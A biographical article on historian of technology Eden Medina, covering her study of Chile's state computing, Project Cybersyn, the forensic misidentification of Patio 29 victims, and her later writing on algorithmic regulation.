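# Eden Medina: the career and work of a historian of technology

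## From electrical engineering to a doctorate at MIT, 1997 to 2005

Eden Medina is a historian of science and technology and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she heads the Program in Science, Technology, and Society. According to her MIT faculty page, she uses the history of science, technology and design to understand political change, especially in Latin America. Most of her best-known work is about Chile.

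Medina graduated from Princeton University in 1997 with a degree in electrical engineering. She also earned a certificate in women's studies, according to *Eden Medina*, Scripps College's notice for a talk she gave there. She then worked as an electrical engineer before starting graduate school, according to *SHASS announces appointments of new program and section heads for 2025-26*, from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences. She has especially credited two scholars with steering her toward her line of research: Angela Creager, a historian of science who advised her at Princeton, and Claire Moses of the University of Maryland. She came to the subject of Chile later, at MIT, where the historian Jeff Ravel introduced her to the presidency of Salvador Allende and afterwards let her teach that history to his undergraduates. She appears mostly as Eden Miller in documents from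 her student years, and as Jessica Eden Miller Medina on her dissertation.

### The field and the degree

Science, technology, and society (STS) is the field that studies how science and technology shape social and political life and are shaped by it. Scholars in MIT's program use the methods of the humanities and social sciences to study science, technology and medicine. The history of technology overlaps with STS but focuses more narrowly on how people in the past invented, bought, altered, used and abandoned machines and techniques. A historian of technology studying a computer asks who paid for it, what the buyers hoped to do with it and whose work it changed, and considers its circuits only so far as they bear on those questions.

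Medina's MIT doctorate was in the "History and Social Study of Science and Technology." MIT created the program in 1988 and has since added anthropology to its name. According to MIT's *Graduate Program*, it was the first new doctoral program the faculty had approved in over twenty years, and it is still one of only two in the humanities there (the other is in philosophy).

MIT's doctorate in Science, Technology, and Society ends in a historical or social-scientific dissertation about science or technology, whereas an engineering doctorate normally ends in a new device, a new method or the analysis of a technical problem. Unlike a general history degree, it also requires technical knowledge. Under the current rules, students must master a field of history or a social science as well as the scientific and engineering concepts behind their topic. The general examination now has three seven-hour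 written parts, which cover the student's main field, a wider field of history or social science, and a common reading list on science and technology. A two-hour oral follows. The rules may have differed in detail when Medina was a student, but the combination suited someone who already knew engineering and needed training in history.

### A history of the state through its computers

Miller Medina (2005) argued in *The State Machine* that the history of computing in Chile is closely tied to the history of the Chilean state. The dissertation's subtitle gives the dates 1964 to 1973, but its account runs from the 1920s to 1991. The title is a pun on a term from computer science, where a state machine is an abstract model that is always in one of several "states" and moves between them according to fixed rules. Medina applied the phrase to the machines that Chilean governments used to count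 the population, plan the economy and coordinate their own offices.

The earliest of these were punch-card tabulators, which sorted and counted data recorded as holes in cards. Historians generally place them among the ancestors of the computer. IBM was exporting them to Chile as early as 1921. In 1925 the state railroad company ordered some for its statistics and finance department, the customs office wanted them for its trade figures, and the government later decided to process the 1930 census with them. Medina's history ends with the closing of ECOM, the state computer enterprise, in 1991. Over this period, Medina followed three political programs that differed in their ideas of a modern Chile and in how they used computers.

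The first was developmentalism, the doctrine that a poorer country can catch up through state-led industrialization, following roughly the path the rich countries took. Eduardo Frei Montalva, the Christian Democrat who was president from 1964 to 1970, pursued it through import substitution, which meant manufacturing in Chile the goods it had been importing. He also welcomed multinational companies and foreign technology. This made him a favorite of the Alliance for Progress, the United States program that provided $22.3 billion in aid to Latin America over ten years. Frei's government used imported computers for state planning, and a state-owned company called EMCO, later renamed ECOM, took charge of how the country used them.

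Allende won the 1970 election as the candidate of Popular Unity, a left-wing coalition, and became Chile's first democratically elected Socialist president. In *Project Cybersyn*, a later account in The MIT Press Reader, Medina described his socialism as a program of peaceful change through existing democratic institutions, in which the state would take over property from foreign multinationals and the Chilean oligarchy and redistribute income. Popular Unity also wanted workers to help run the nationalized factories. Project Cybersyn, the computing project that interested Medina most, was a computer and telex system that the government began building in 1971 to help manage nationalized industry but never completed.

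Cybersyn took its name and its theory from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its behavior and corrects itself. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Cybernetics for the People* while still a doctoral candidate, Medina gave breathing as an example of the kind of control the project's designers had in mind. The lungs normally work on their own, but the brain can change the rate when a person goes swimming. Stafford Beer, the British consultant who designed Cybersyn, had applied such ideas to companies and governments. He called this management cybernetics and, according to the New Statesman, defined it as "the science of effective organisation".

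The armed forces overthrew Allende on September 11, 1973, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990. His government turned to neoliberalism, the program of leaving the economy to free markets and private firms, and state computing gave way to a private computer industry. The state withdrew only selectively, however. Medina also described how the dictatorship used computers to share intelligence and control the population.

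Medina used this material to ask how economic policy and political events shaped the technology Chile had, and what historians can learn from computers by reading them as texts. Medina also asked how Chile's leaders used computers in their attempts to control the country's social, economic and political development.

Her answer to the first drew on dependency theory, a set of ideas from the 1960s about why poorer economies stay poor. In the version by the sociologists Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, Latin American economies could not generate the technology and capital they needed to grow and had to get them from industrial countries, on those countries' terms. Computers fit this account well, because Chile imported all of its machines. In the 1920s they came from IBM in New York, and in the 1960s from IBM in France and two American firms, National Cash Register and Burroughs.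 Until the 1970s, purchases depended on trade agreements and foreign loans, and training people to run the equipment depended on visiting experts or study abroad.

This put Miller Medina in an awkward position within her own discipline. Historians of technology had worked to discredit technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society merely adjusts. She agreed that people have choices about technology, but argued that a dependent country has fewer. She also had reservations about dependency theory, which she called "suggestive, if overly deterministic". A government could put an imported machine to a use its makers had never considered, and she thought Cybersyn was an example.

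Medina took the idea of reading computers as texts partly from Louis Althusser, the French Marxist philosopher, who argued that ideology exists in practices and rituals as much as in people's heads. In his example, someone who kneels and moves their lips in prayer will believe. Althusser denied that ideology is material in the way a paving stone is. Medina replied that a paving stone can carry the marks of ideological practice, and that a machine can too. A computer system determines what officials will count, who will report to whom and which experts everyone else must rely on. Its design is therefore evidence of what its builders wanted the state to be, and a historian can compare it with their speeches.

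On control, Medina addressed a gap in the work of the historian Mario Góngora, who had argued that the state created the Chilean nation but never specified which techniques it used. She suggested several, including the census, the national identification number and the machines that processed such records. With tabulators, officials could collect, combine and rearrange figures from Patagonia to the Atacama Desert, and so picture a long and varied country as a single whole. She did not claim that computers alone had produced a national identity.

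The evidence that computing served all three ideologies in turn is uneven. Allende's three years take up about 145 of the roughly 330 pages of text, Frei's six years a little under sixty, and the neoliberal turn an epilogue of about thirty, so the claim is much better supported for socialism than for neoliberalism. Medina also defined each period's ideology only by the declared program and public beliefs of the president in office. This keeps the comparison manageable, but readers learn less about what opponents, or the technicians themselves, thought the machines were for. She left out computing inside the armed forces, which matters little before 1973, because the Chilean military stood apart from the universities and the civilian administration, but is a bigger omission after the coup, when the military was the government.

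The imbalance probably reflects how the project grew. In May 2002, MIT News' *Dibner Institute announces resident fellows for 2002-2003* listed the project's title as "Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation: Socialist Cybernetics in Allende's Chile". MIT Western Hemisphere Project's *Archives* shows that she was still speaking on "socialist cybernetics" in March 2003. By that July, a federal grant was supporting the work under its final title, and the subject had widened from one project under Allende to the Chilean state's use of computers over most of a century.

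### Interviews thirty years after the coup

Medina drew on archives and about forty oral history interviews she recorded on three continents between 2001 and 2004. Her written sources included technical reports, design drawings, computer printouts, newspapers, photographs and folk song lyrics from collections in Chile, Britain and the United States. She needed this range of sources because book burnings under the dictatorship had left gaps in Chilean libraries, and flooding, mold and office moves had destroyed many of the remaining records.

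She opened the dissertation with a July 2003 interview with Vicente Poblete, a sociologist whom Allende's government had sent to manage a small nationalized textile factory. After he revived it, the government made him general manager of the Yarur mill, the largest textile plant in Chile and the first factory nationalized under pressure from its workers. Medina went to see him because Yarur was also among the first factories linked to Cybersyn, but the interview did not produce what she had come for. After the coup the military held Poblete for 744 days. He was among the many prisoners in Santiago's National Stadium, where he suffered physical and psychological torture.

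They talked for three hours. Poblete remembered a good deal about Yarur, but not the computer system. He may have forgotten it because Cybersyn meant little to the people running the factories, or simply because thirty years, old age and torture had damaged his memory. A single interview can't settle which, and Miller Medina did not use it that way. She concluded from the conversation that anyone researching the history of computing in Chile will inevitably encounter the history of political violence and repression, or at the very least of bitter political conflict. In the interviews, people were also recovering memories they had buried or kept quiet about, and she came to see her questions as part of a wider effort to restore the national memory.

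The thirtieth anniversary of the coup fell on September 11, 2003, in the middle of Medina's research, and the commemorations made Chileans more willing to talk. The anniversary also complicated the testimony, because her interviewees were coming to terms with the period while they described it to her. Poblete, who had been proud to be called a socialist under Allende, insisted in 2003 that he had been an academic and not a leftist. Medina compared the accounts with one another and with the documents, and treated none of them as an objective record.

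Interviews could also show where a project had fallen short of its designers' hopes. In *Santiago Dreaming*, a Guardian article for the anniversary, Beckett (2003) quoted Medina as saying that some of the people she had talked to had found getting statistics out of the factories "like pulling teeth". She also told him that Beer's scientists had dealt mainly with managers, which was awkward for a project meant to give workers a larger say.

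The press coverage and her talks in Santiago brought the research to Chileans while she was still writing. Many of the science and engineering students she met there knew the standard story of computing from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates, but not their own country's part in it. In *Computer Memory, Collective Memory*, Medina (2005) drew on this experience to argue that histories of computing contribute to collective memory, and that they matter most in countries where knowledge of the past has been erased or suppressed.

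### Committee and funding

Three scholars supervised Medina's doctoral work. David Mindell, her advisor, held MIT's chair in the history of engineering and manufacturing and, according to MIT News' *Dibner Institute names 2003-04 Fellows* (2003), was about to write a book on the computing and control systems of the Apollo moon program. Peter Winn, who wrote about the Yarur mill in *Weavers of Revolution* (1986), shared his Chilean contacts with her and advised her on obtaining archival material and interviews. Hugh Gusterson contributed an anthropologist's perspective. Medina had taken classes with all three, and each read multiple drafts.

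The Dibner Institute for the History of Science and Technology, a research center at MIT, paid her tuition and living costs as a graduate fellow from 2002 to 2004. The STS program covered another three years through fellowships and teaching assistantships. For the fieldwork she had a predissertation fellowship from the Social Science Research Council and the American Council of Learned Societies, and a $12,000 grant that ran from July 2003 to June 2005. The National Science Foundation's *The State Machine* (2003) describes the grant, which was for two research trips to Chile, the second to work in the holdings of IBM Chile. Part of the justification in its abstract was that the discipline had concentrated on the United States and Europe and "overlooked the developing world".

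The Charles Babbage Institute, an archive and research center for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota, also awarded Medina its Tomash Fellowship, which the university's *Past Tomash Fellows* dates to 2003–04. Two universities in Santiago gave her visiting positions, one in political science and one in industrial engineering. An MIT Provost's Fellowship supported her final year of writing, which she spent partly at Indiana University, where she already had a job lined up. She submitted the dissertation in May 2005.

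## Indiana University and the books on technology in Latin America, 2004 to 2016

Indiana University's School of Informatics offered Medina a job while she was working on her dissertation, and gave her a year to finish it before she had to teach. In the acknowledgements, she thanked the school's dean, Mike Dunn, for doing everything in his power to make the appointment possible. She also thanked colleagues in Bloomington who already worked on the social side of computing, including Jean Camp, David Hakken and William Aspray.

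Informatics at Indiana covers computing and its uses and effects, so Medina, a historian with an engineering degree, fitted in more easily than she might have in an ordinary computer science department. She started as an assistant professor and became an associate professor of informatics and computing, probably in 2011 or later, since she won the university's award for junior faculty in 2011. According to her profile at Indiana University Bloomington, she also held an adjunct post in the history department and an affiliated one in the law school.

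From 2012 to 2016 she directed the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics. In *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, Kling (2000) defined social informatics as research on the design, uses and consequences of information technologies that takes into account "their interaction with institutional and cultural contexts". One of his examples was the electronic scientific journal. An engineer might ask whether the software delivers articles quickly and reliably, while a social informatics researcher would also ask whether scientists trust the journal and whether their universities count articles in it toward promotion.

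Kling had started the center around 1996, when he joined Indiana's library school. According to the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics, his sudden death in 2003 put its activities on hold until several faculty members, some of them his protégés, revived the work. The center took his name in 2004 and the informatics school became a co-sponsor, so Medina arrived during the rebuilding. The center runs seminars, hosts visiting scholars and publishes working papers. At Indiana, Medina taught social informatics and the ethics of computing and information, along with courses on data in society and on the First Amendment's relation to technology.

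### Following a factory figure through Cybersyn

Medina's best-known work from the Indiana years is about Project Cybersyn, which Beer designed with a team of Chileans. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the State Development Corporation (CORFO), wrote to Beer in July 1971 for advice on managing the industries the government was nationalizing. By the end of that year the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and needed a way to keep track of them.

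The system tracked figures such as a textile mill's daily output of cloth. Operations researchers (specialists in the mathematics of running organizations) first had to study each enterprise, choose which figures to track and set an acceptable range for each, according to the account Medina adapted from her book for The MIT Press Reader.

The mill would then send its figure to CORFO in Santiago every day by telex, a machine for sending typed messages. Telex was cheap, and the state telecommunications company already had 400 machines in storage, which the previous government had bought in the 1960s and never installed. The team could start without spending scarce foreign currency on imports, at a time when the United States was cutting off Chile's credit.

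The figure went from CORFO to a mainframe at ECOM, the state computer company. ECOM owned four mainframes, all in high demand, and its director offered Beer time on only one. Cybersyn was a network of telex machines with one computer at the center. Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, called it "an early computer network", and many readers have mistakenly taken this to mean a network of computers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *Project Cybersyn*, a set of notes on Medina's later book, admitted that he had made this mistake.

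On the mainframe, a program called Cyberstride would check whether the figure meant anything. It used a method that the statisticians Harrison and Stevens had published in 1971, which applies Bayes' rule to a series of measurements. When a new figure $x$ arrives, the program updates the probability of each possible explanation $h$:

$$P(h \mid x) \propto P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

An explanation is more probable if it was already likely and if it would make the new figure likely. The possible explanations in Cyberstride were a linear trend, an exponential trend, a sudden step to a new level, and an anomaly after which output would return to normal.

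In an invented example, a mill that usually weaves 1,000 meters a day reports 800. At first the program might give an 80% probability to a temporary problem and 20% to a lasting drop. The next day the mill reports 800 again. A figure that low might have a 2% chance if the problem was temporary and had ended, and a 50% chance if the drop was lasting. Multiplying gives 0.016 for the temporary problem and 0.10 for the lasting drop, so the probability of a lasting drop rises from 20% to about 86%, and the program might now issue a warning that it wouldn't have issued after the first day.

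The warning was supposed to go back to the mill first, and its managers would have some time to fix the problem before anyone above them stepped in. Beer thought the government could then give up its long monthly and yearly reports and concentrate on the industries that most needed help.

The operations room in Santiago was at the top. It had a wall of screens, swivel chairs with controls in the armrests, and red lights that flashed for economic emergencies. Officials there would see the mill's trouble alongside data from other industries. They would also use CHECO, a simulator of the Chilean economy, to test long-term policies before adopting them.

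Beer's team got parts of this working quickly. The London office of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of Cyberstride, and ECOM sent out its first results in mid-March 1972, about four months after Beer's arrival. Chilean engineers were to write the permanent version, which required a study of every nationalized enterprise. The operations room was a prototype when Allende visited it at the end of that year. Its screens showed slides and were not connected to the computer. Graphic designers drew every chart by hand.

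### The argument of "Cybernetic Revolutionaries"

*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) tells the story of Allende's peaceful socialism and the computer system together, as two utopian projects that neither the government nor the engineers could finish. In a reply to commentators on the book, Medina called politics and technology black boxes, things people talk about without looking inside, and wrote that she used the history of each to open the other.

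Beer had spent years on the problem of how a large organization can stay stable without taking away the independence of its parts. His answer was the Viable System Model, whose structure he took from the human nervous system. Allende faced a similar problem because he wanted to expand the state while keeping Chile's civil liberties and democratic institutions. In a 2012 article for Cabinet, Medina described Beer explaining the model to Allende through an interpreter. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, grasped the biology at once.

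In a review of *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* for the Revista de Gestión Pública, Fernández Abara (2013) pointed out that Beer and the Chilean government also needed each other for practical reasons. The government needed new ways to run its factories, and the centralized methods of most socialist countries clashed with its promise of worker participation. Cyberneticians were still seeking scientific respectability for their field, and nobody had tried cybernetics in management on such a scale.

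Beer's political ambitions for Cybersyn grew as he worked on it. By late 1972 he was insisting that workers should control the system and have access to the operations room. He also wanted workers to design the models of their own factories, because nobody was better qualified than "the man whose life is spent working in it".

Little of this happened. Engineers decided what to measure, and ordinary workers had almost no part in it. Some of the project's leaders mainly wanted higher output under conventional top-down management, while others hoped to prepare for worker participation, and they argued over whether the project was technocratic. People on the project also had different ideas of who counted as a worker. The operations room had no keyboards, so people who couldn't type could use it. But according to Fernández Abara, participants also discussed dispensing with women's labor, which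 they automatically took to mean secretarial work.

The protection for factory managers also failed. When Cyberstride detected a problem, the staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and Raúl Espejo, the project's director, at the same time. Shalizi cites Medina's remark that someone from the telex room might have undone the safeguard just by walking down the hall. I think this is one of the book's most useful observations, because better hardware wouldn't have fixed the problem. The managers' independence depended on who received the alerts, and the staff could change that without changing the software.

 

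Delay was a more basic problem. The figures took so long to travel from the factory through the mainframe and back that warnings arrived too late to prevent anything. Busy managers then had little reason to keep sending data, which delayed the warnings further. Fernández Abara adds that some managers distrusted the project from the start, partly because they feared for their standing in the factory.

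### The strike and the coup

The telex network was the most useful part of Cybersyn, though for a purpose its designers hadn't planned. In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government extended the network beyond industry, from Arica in the far north to Punta Arenas in the far south, and used it to locate trucks, fuel and open roads. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Medina concluded that the network helped the government survive.

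That conclusion is reasonable, but it is little evidence in favor of cybernetics. Shalizi notes that officials seem to have used neither Cyberstride nor the operations room during the strike, and that the strike ended in a political compromise when Allende brought generals into his cabinet. On his reading of Medina's evidence, the telex network gave the government time and a better bargaining position.

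Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the strike. Flores still thought Cybersyn was useful, but he came to believe it could do nothing about runaway inflation, falling copper prices, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. Beer wanted to extend it from production to distribution and consumption. Meanwhile the opposition attacked it as a tool of government surveillance. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, the telex network could still show which roads were open but not prevent attacks on the trucks.

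A few days before the coup, Allende asked to have the operations room moved to the presidential palace, but the move never happened. Medina wrote in The MIT Press Reader that his reasons are unclear. Shalizi gathers from the book that Allende probably wanted to be closer to the telex network.

Medina concluded that political context can open up new technological possibilities and can also close them off, whatever the merits of the technology. There is strong evidence that it can open them up. Beer had written about a "Liberty Machine" of linked operations rooms before he went to Chile, but he got the chance to build one only because a government was trying to run a newly nationalized economy. Medina is also right that politics can close them off, since the coup would have ended Cybersyn however good it was. But Cybersyn might not have worked even if the government had lasted, because the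 delays and the reluctant managers were there before the coup. Shalizi guesses that a finished Cybersyn would have been an early version of what managers now call a dashboard, a display that tracks performance figures and flags changes. He thinks that could have been useful, but no substitute for markets and certainly not a decentralized planning system.

### From article to book, and the book's reception

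Medina had published a shorter version of this history in the Journal of Latin American Studies in August 2006, under the title she had used for her project at the Dibner Institute. In it she described how the team built the system, how its structure reflected the government's socialism and what it contributed to Allende's administration. The book covers a longer period. In her reply to commentators, Medina stressed its argument that Cybersyn depended on Chile's earlier investment in tabulating machines and computers, which went back to the 1920s. Beer could get the machines and people he needed largely because the government of Frei, an opponent of Allende, had already created a state computer company.

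The book also follows the people in it past 1973. Beer gave up some of his comfortable habits and began studying Marxism. Flores went to prison and into exile, then became a successful businessman.

Fernández Abara praised the book's many and varied sources, and thought Medina had shown how technology and politics influence each other. He especially liked her contribution to the study of technology transfer, which usually treats developing countries as places where inventions arrive. He had reservations about Cybersyn, which he thought concentrated too much on production and too little on the rest of the economy. Suzanne Moon, in a review for the American Historical Review quoted by Penguin Random House, called the book "indispensable reading for historians of Latin America and historians of technology alike".

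Shalizi found one real gap in the book, which doesn't discuss whether factories would report honestly. Cybersyn could work only if they did, and managers might have had reasons to hide problems, exaggerate their difficulties or seek easier targets. He suggests that the problem may not have occurred to anyone at the time, since false figures would have mattered only if Cybersyn had become important.

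The book has appeared in Spanish and Chinese. In Chile, Medina's research inspired a science fiction book and a historical exhibit at the cultural center of the presidential palace.

### "Beyond Imported Magic" and IBM in Chile

Medina's other major book from this period, *Beyond Imported Magic* (2014), widened the argument from Chile to Latin America. It is a collection of essays on science and technology in the region, edited by Medina, da Costa Marques and Holmes. The "imported magic" of the title is the idea that science and technology come from rich countries, arrive unchanged and work the same way everywhere. The editors and contributors argued that people in Latin America also invent things and alter what they import.

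Morgan Ames's chapter on Paraguay, for example, is about the XO, a cheap laptop that the American project One Laptop per Child designed for children in poor countries. The designers hoped children would use it to teach themselves programming, but many of the Paraguayan children were more interested in music, videos and games. Ames treated the children and the local people who ran the program as helping to decide what the laptop was for, whereas on the "imported magic" view the project simply failed to deliver what its designers intended.

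Medina also worked with Michael Lemon on a chapter reviewing what historians had written about technology in Latin America. The edited volume makes a simple account of diffusion hard to defend, because in case after case what happened to a technology depended on people whom that account leaves out. The cases differ a great deal, though, and an edited volume can't prove a general theory.

She had already looked at the exporter's side in "Big Blue in the Bottomless Pit", a 2008 article on the early years of IBM in Chile. She attributed the company's dominance of the Chilean computer market to Chilean history as well as to IBM's own strategy. The article appeared in the IEEE Annals of the History of Computing, where she was an associate editor from 2008 to 2012. She later applied the approach beyond computers in an essay on a large concrete panel and an article, written with Stephanie Kane and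 Daniel Michler, on Chilean cities and the earthquake of February 27, 2010.

### Honors

Four of the eight honors listed below were for Medina's work on Cybersyn. The IEEE, the international engineering society, gave her the first for her research on Chile's experiments with cybernetics and socialism, according to the author note at the bookseller Abbey's. The details of the others come from Indiana University Bloomington.

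| Year | Honor | Giver | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Life Members' Prize in Electrical History | IEEE | Research on cybernetics and socialism in Chile |
| 2011 | Outstanding Junior Faculty Award | Indiana University | Achievement as a junior faculty member |
| 2012 | Trustees Teaching Award | Indiana University | Teaching |
| 2012 | Fulbright Specialist | Fulbright program | Engineering education, at the Universidad de Chile's computer science department |
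| 2012 | Edelstein Prize | Society for the History of Technology (SHOT) | *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, as an outstanding book in the history of technology |
| 2012 | Computer History Museum Prize | SHOT's special interest group on computers, information and society | *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, as an outstanding book in the history of computing |
| 2014 | Book prize, honorable mention | Latin American Studies Association, Recent History and Memory Section | *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* |
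| 2016 | Amsterdamska Award | European Association for the Study of Science and Technology | *Beyond Imported Magic*, as the best collaborative work in an edited volume |

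## Law, human rights evidence and algorithms, 2012 to 2019

In 2012 the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation gave Medina a $299,990 New Directions Fellowship for a project called "Historical Perspectives on Information Technology and Human Rights". The foundation offers these fellowships to humanities scholars who want formal training in a field outside their own. Medina chose law, and in 2014 she completed a Master of Studies in Law at Yale Law School, a one-year degree for people from other disciplines who want to learn how lawyers reason but don't plan to practice law.

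The training suited her next subject, the history of the forensic methods Chilean scientists use to match skeletons to missing people. A judge makes the final decision on each match, so a historian of these methods also has to understand what a court accepts as proof. In 2015 the National Science Foundation awarded her $224,171 for "A Study of Computer-Mediated Evidence in Cases of Human Rights Violations". Indiana University Bloomington lists both grants, along with an affiliated fellowship at Yale's Information Society Project, a center for research on law and information technology. Her affiliated post in Indiana's law school probably dates from 2015 or early 2016, since it appears in her author note from March 2016 but not in the one from a 2015 article.

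### The skeletons from Patio 29

Medina's main case was Patio 29, a section of Santiago's General Cemetery. Many of the people the military killed after the 1973 coup were buried there in graves marked "NN" for *nomen nescio*, Latin for "I do not know the name". The military later moved many of the bodies to hide its crimes. According to Medina and Sandberg Wiener's *Science and Harm in Human Rights Cases* (2016), forensic scientists exhumed 125 bodies from 107 graves in 1991, a year after the return to democracy, and later found one more body. Undark's *Grave Mistakes* (2025) gives the number of graves as 106.

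The new government badly wanted to identify these bodies because doing so would let it acknowledge the killings without punishing anyone. The military was still too powerful for the government to prosecute Pinochet, and President Patricio Aylwin promised justice only "to the extent possible".

The anthropologists and archaeologists who led the dig had trained under Clyde Snow, an American who had adapted forensic anthropology to mass killings. They and the state's Medical Legal Service (SML) examined the skeletons separately, in the same building. For each possible match, they compared a file on the bones with a file on the missing person, which drew on medical and dental records, photographs and interviews with relatives. A gold filling or a healed fracture might link the two. But most of the skeletons belonged to men between 25 and 40, and the files on the missing often contained little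 to distinguish one man from another.

The conference paper *Computers and the Making and Unmaking of Truth in Post-Pinochet Chile* (Medina, 2016) described how the Chilean team used computers for craniofacial superimposition. In this technique, scientists lay a partly transparent image of a skull over a photograph of the missing person and judge how well the anatomy lines up. Other scientists had used a form of it to help identify Josef Mengele and Che Guevara. DNA analysis was still new, and Chile had no laboratories for it. The SML identified 96 skeletons between 1993 and 2002, and used DNA only to help with the last of them.

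Superimposition is much better at ruling people out than at confirming who they are. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one in ten skulls fits any given photograph well enough to pass. A skull that doesn't fit probably belongs to someone else. But if the missing man is among the 126 skeletons, his skull will fit and so will about a dozen others, so any one match has only about a 7% chance of being right. Height, age and teeth can improve those odds, but they help less when the men were alike. Scientists had already raised doubts about using the technique for positive identification. Healy and Stephan (2023), in *Perspective distortion tolerances and skull-face registration in craniofacial superimposition*, report that it is now strongly recommended that the technique be used only for exclusion.

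Flor Lazo's family was among those the SML misled. Armed men took her father and two brothers from their home in Paine, south of Santiago, in October 1973. In late 1994 a doctor at the SML showed her a skeleton and told her it was her brother Rodolfo. Lazo told Undark that she believed it because she believed in science. The family held an all-night wake and buried the bones, but her mother never accepted the identification, which was wrong.

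By then the SML had reasons to doubt its results. Iván Cáceres, a leader of the dig, had warned the judge in 1994 that some identifications were wrong. In 1995 a team at the University of Glasgow questioned several more, including three sets of bones that families had already received. The SML filed the Glasgow report away without telling the families or the judge, who had authorized sending the samples to Scotland but never asked about the findings. In 2005 a new judge ordered the skeletons exhumed again for DNA testing. The government announced eight errors in 2006 and eventually told 48 of the 96 families that they had the wrong body.

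Superimposition was only one cause of the errors. The SML's own 2006 audit found that scientists' knowledge of the individual cases had unconsciously biased their analysis, and that they lacked access to journals in their specialties. The government could also have made mitochondrial DNA tests routine in the 1990s. These tests can expose a mistaken identification, though they can't prove who someone was, because people share this DNA with other relatives in the maternal line.

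In *Knowledge and ignorance in forensic identification*, Medina (2024) later traced the errors back to the dictatorship. She drew on agnotology, the study of how people and institutions produce ignorance, and used examples from the state, a human rights organization and a university department under military surveillance. She argued that the dictatorship had obstructed both science and human rights work, and that the resulting gaps in knowledge still affected the identifications after it ended.

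### What the state owes the families

Medina wrote the 2016 essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum with Ilan Sandberg Wiener, a human rights lawyer in Santiago. International law obliges states to investigate forced disappearances until they have found and identified the victim, but it doesn't specify how. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also repeatedly treated suffering a state causes families during reparation as a possible violation of their right to mental and moral integrity. Medina and Sandberg Wiener argued that returning the wrong body is such a violation. They called the harm revictimization, meaning that the response to a crime injures its victims again. One relative said the error had made him the child of a disappeared person again.

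They recommended that states treat identification as part of the reparation they owe, with a duty to keep the risk of error low as well as to end the family's uncertainty. In practice this would mean:

- using the best scientific methods available, with help from other countries if necessary;
- explaining the risk of a mistake clearly enough for families to ask informed questions;
- letting families or their representatives observe the identification process and challenge it;
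- making doubts about the methods public, and answering them publicly.

The case for disclosure is very strong, because families and the judge could have demanded further tests ten years earlier if the SML had passed on the Glasgow report. Medina and Sandberg Wiener wanted families to observe the science, whereas in the 1990s families had mainly supplied information and received results. The case for this kind of participation is harder to make, because closeness to families may have contributed to the errors. Luis Cabo-Perez, a forensic anthropologist at Mercyhurst University, told Undark that a scientist who has just met grieving parents will want the next skeleton to be their child. A laboratory could perhaps let families observe and still keep them away from the people examining the bones, but the essay doesn't explain how.

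Chile has since reorganized the SML and trained new specialists. According to *Validation and recalibration of sex estimation methods using pubic nonmetric traits*, a study of methods for examining Chilean remains, the SML has made positive identifications only through DNA analysis in accredited international laboratories since 2007. Trust has recovered more slowly. Some families doubt the DNA results too, and in 2023 a government official joked that SML staff couldn't attend a meeting about the disappeared because people would throw vegetables at them.

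### A "decentered" computer history

In *Forensic Identification in the Aftermath of Human Rights Crimes in Chile*, Medina (2018) used the same history to address a problem in her own field. Historians of computing had begun to study computers in more areas of life, and she thought they risked overstating the machines' importance. She proposed that historians "decenter" the computer: they would still follow it, but as one part of a larger story. Here that story is Chile's search for truth, justice and reconciliation, and the computer is useful because it shows how officials and judges approached the dictatorship's crimes.

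The approach fits Patio 29 well. Someone writing a history of the software alone might conclude that it failed and miss the unread Glasgow report, the poor files on the missing and the political pressure for names. But the approach also raises the question of how much the computer mattered. Scientists can superimpose a skull and a face with ordinary photographs or video, and a team with the same habits could have made many of the same mistakes that way. The best argument for including the computer is its effect on other people. In *SHOT Awards 2019* (2019), the prize committee of the Society for the History of Technology credited Medina with showing how early computer-based superimposition influenced judges, relatives and the public, and noted that Chile kept relying on the technique even after DNA testing was widespread.

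The committee gave the article the 2019 Abbott Payson Usher Prize, for the best scholarly work the society had published in the previous three years. It praised the article for being "not a celebratory story" of a decisive new technology. Medina was also a judge that year for the society's Bernard S. Finn IEEE History Prize, which she had won in 2007 under its earlier name.

She also planned a book on the subject, *Bones and Lives: Making and Unmaking Truth After Dictatorship*, under contract with Duke University Press. It does not appear to have been published. Her MIT faculty page still lists the research as current but does not mention the book.

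Her other work on law and government includes a 2018 chapter on international organizations and technologies of governance, which she wrote with eleven others for the International Panel on Social Progress. She also co-wrote a Spanish-language volume on technology and law in Latin America with Rubiano Galvis, Ángel Botero and colleagues (2025).

### Cybersyn as algorithmic regulation

Medina returned to Cybersyn to ask what lessons it offered governments that were collecting far more data than Allende's had. In 2013 the publisher Tim O'Reilly advocated "algorithmic regulation", in which governments use data and software to monitor behavior and adjust rules or their enforcement. Policy makers would choose an outcome, measure in real time whether they were achieving it, use algorithms to make these adjustments, and periodically check that the algorithms were working.

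Medina argued in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015) that Cybersyn was an early example of such regulation. Allende's government wanted higher industrial output, collected production figures every day and had software to flag factories in trouble. The final step was to check the algorithms, but the coup ended the project before anyone could do much of this. The article appeared in the journal Kybernetes and grew out of a keynote she gave in Ibagué, Colombia, in 2014. She had already published a popular version, *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015), in the socialist magazine Jacobin.

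Medina drew five lessons in the Kybernetes article. She acknowledged that parts of the argument were speculative because nobody knows how Cybersyn would have worked in the long run. Some of the lessons depend on that speculation much more than others.

In the United States, the labor scholar Harry Braverman was finding that computers sped up work and left workers with less skill. Beer's plan for workers to model their own factories came out of his work for a government that prioritized employment and worker participation. This is good evidence that a government can change what a designer tries to do, but much weaker evidence that it can change what gets built, because little came of the plan. Medina also noticed a danger that Beer had missed. Once workers' knowledge was in the software, a less friendly government might no longer need the workers.

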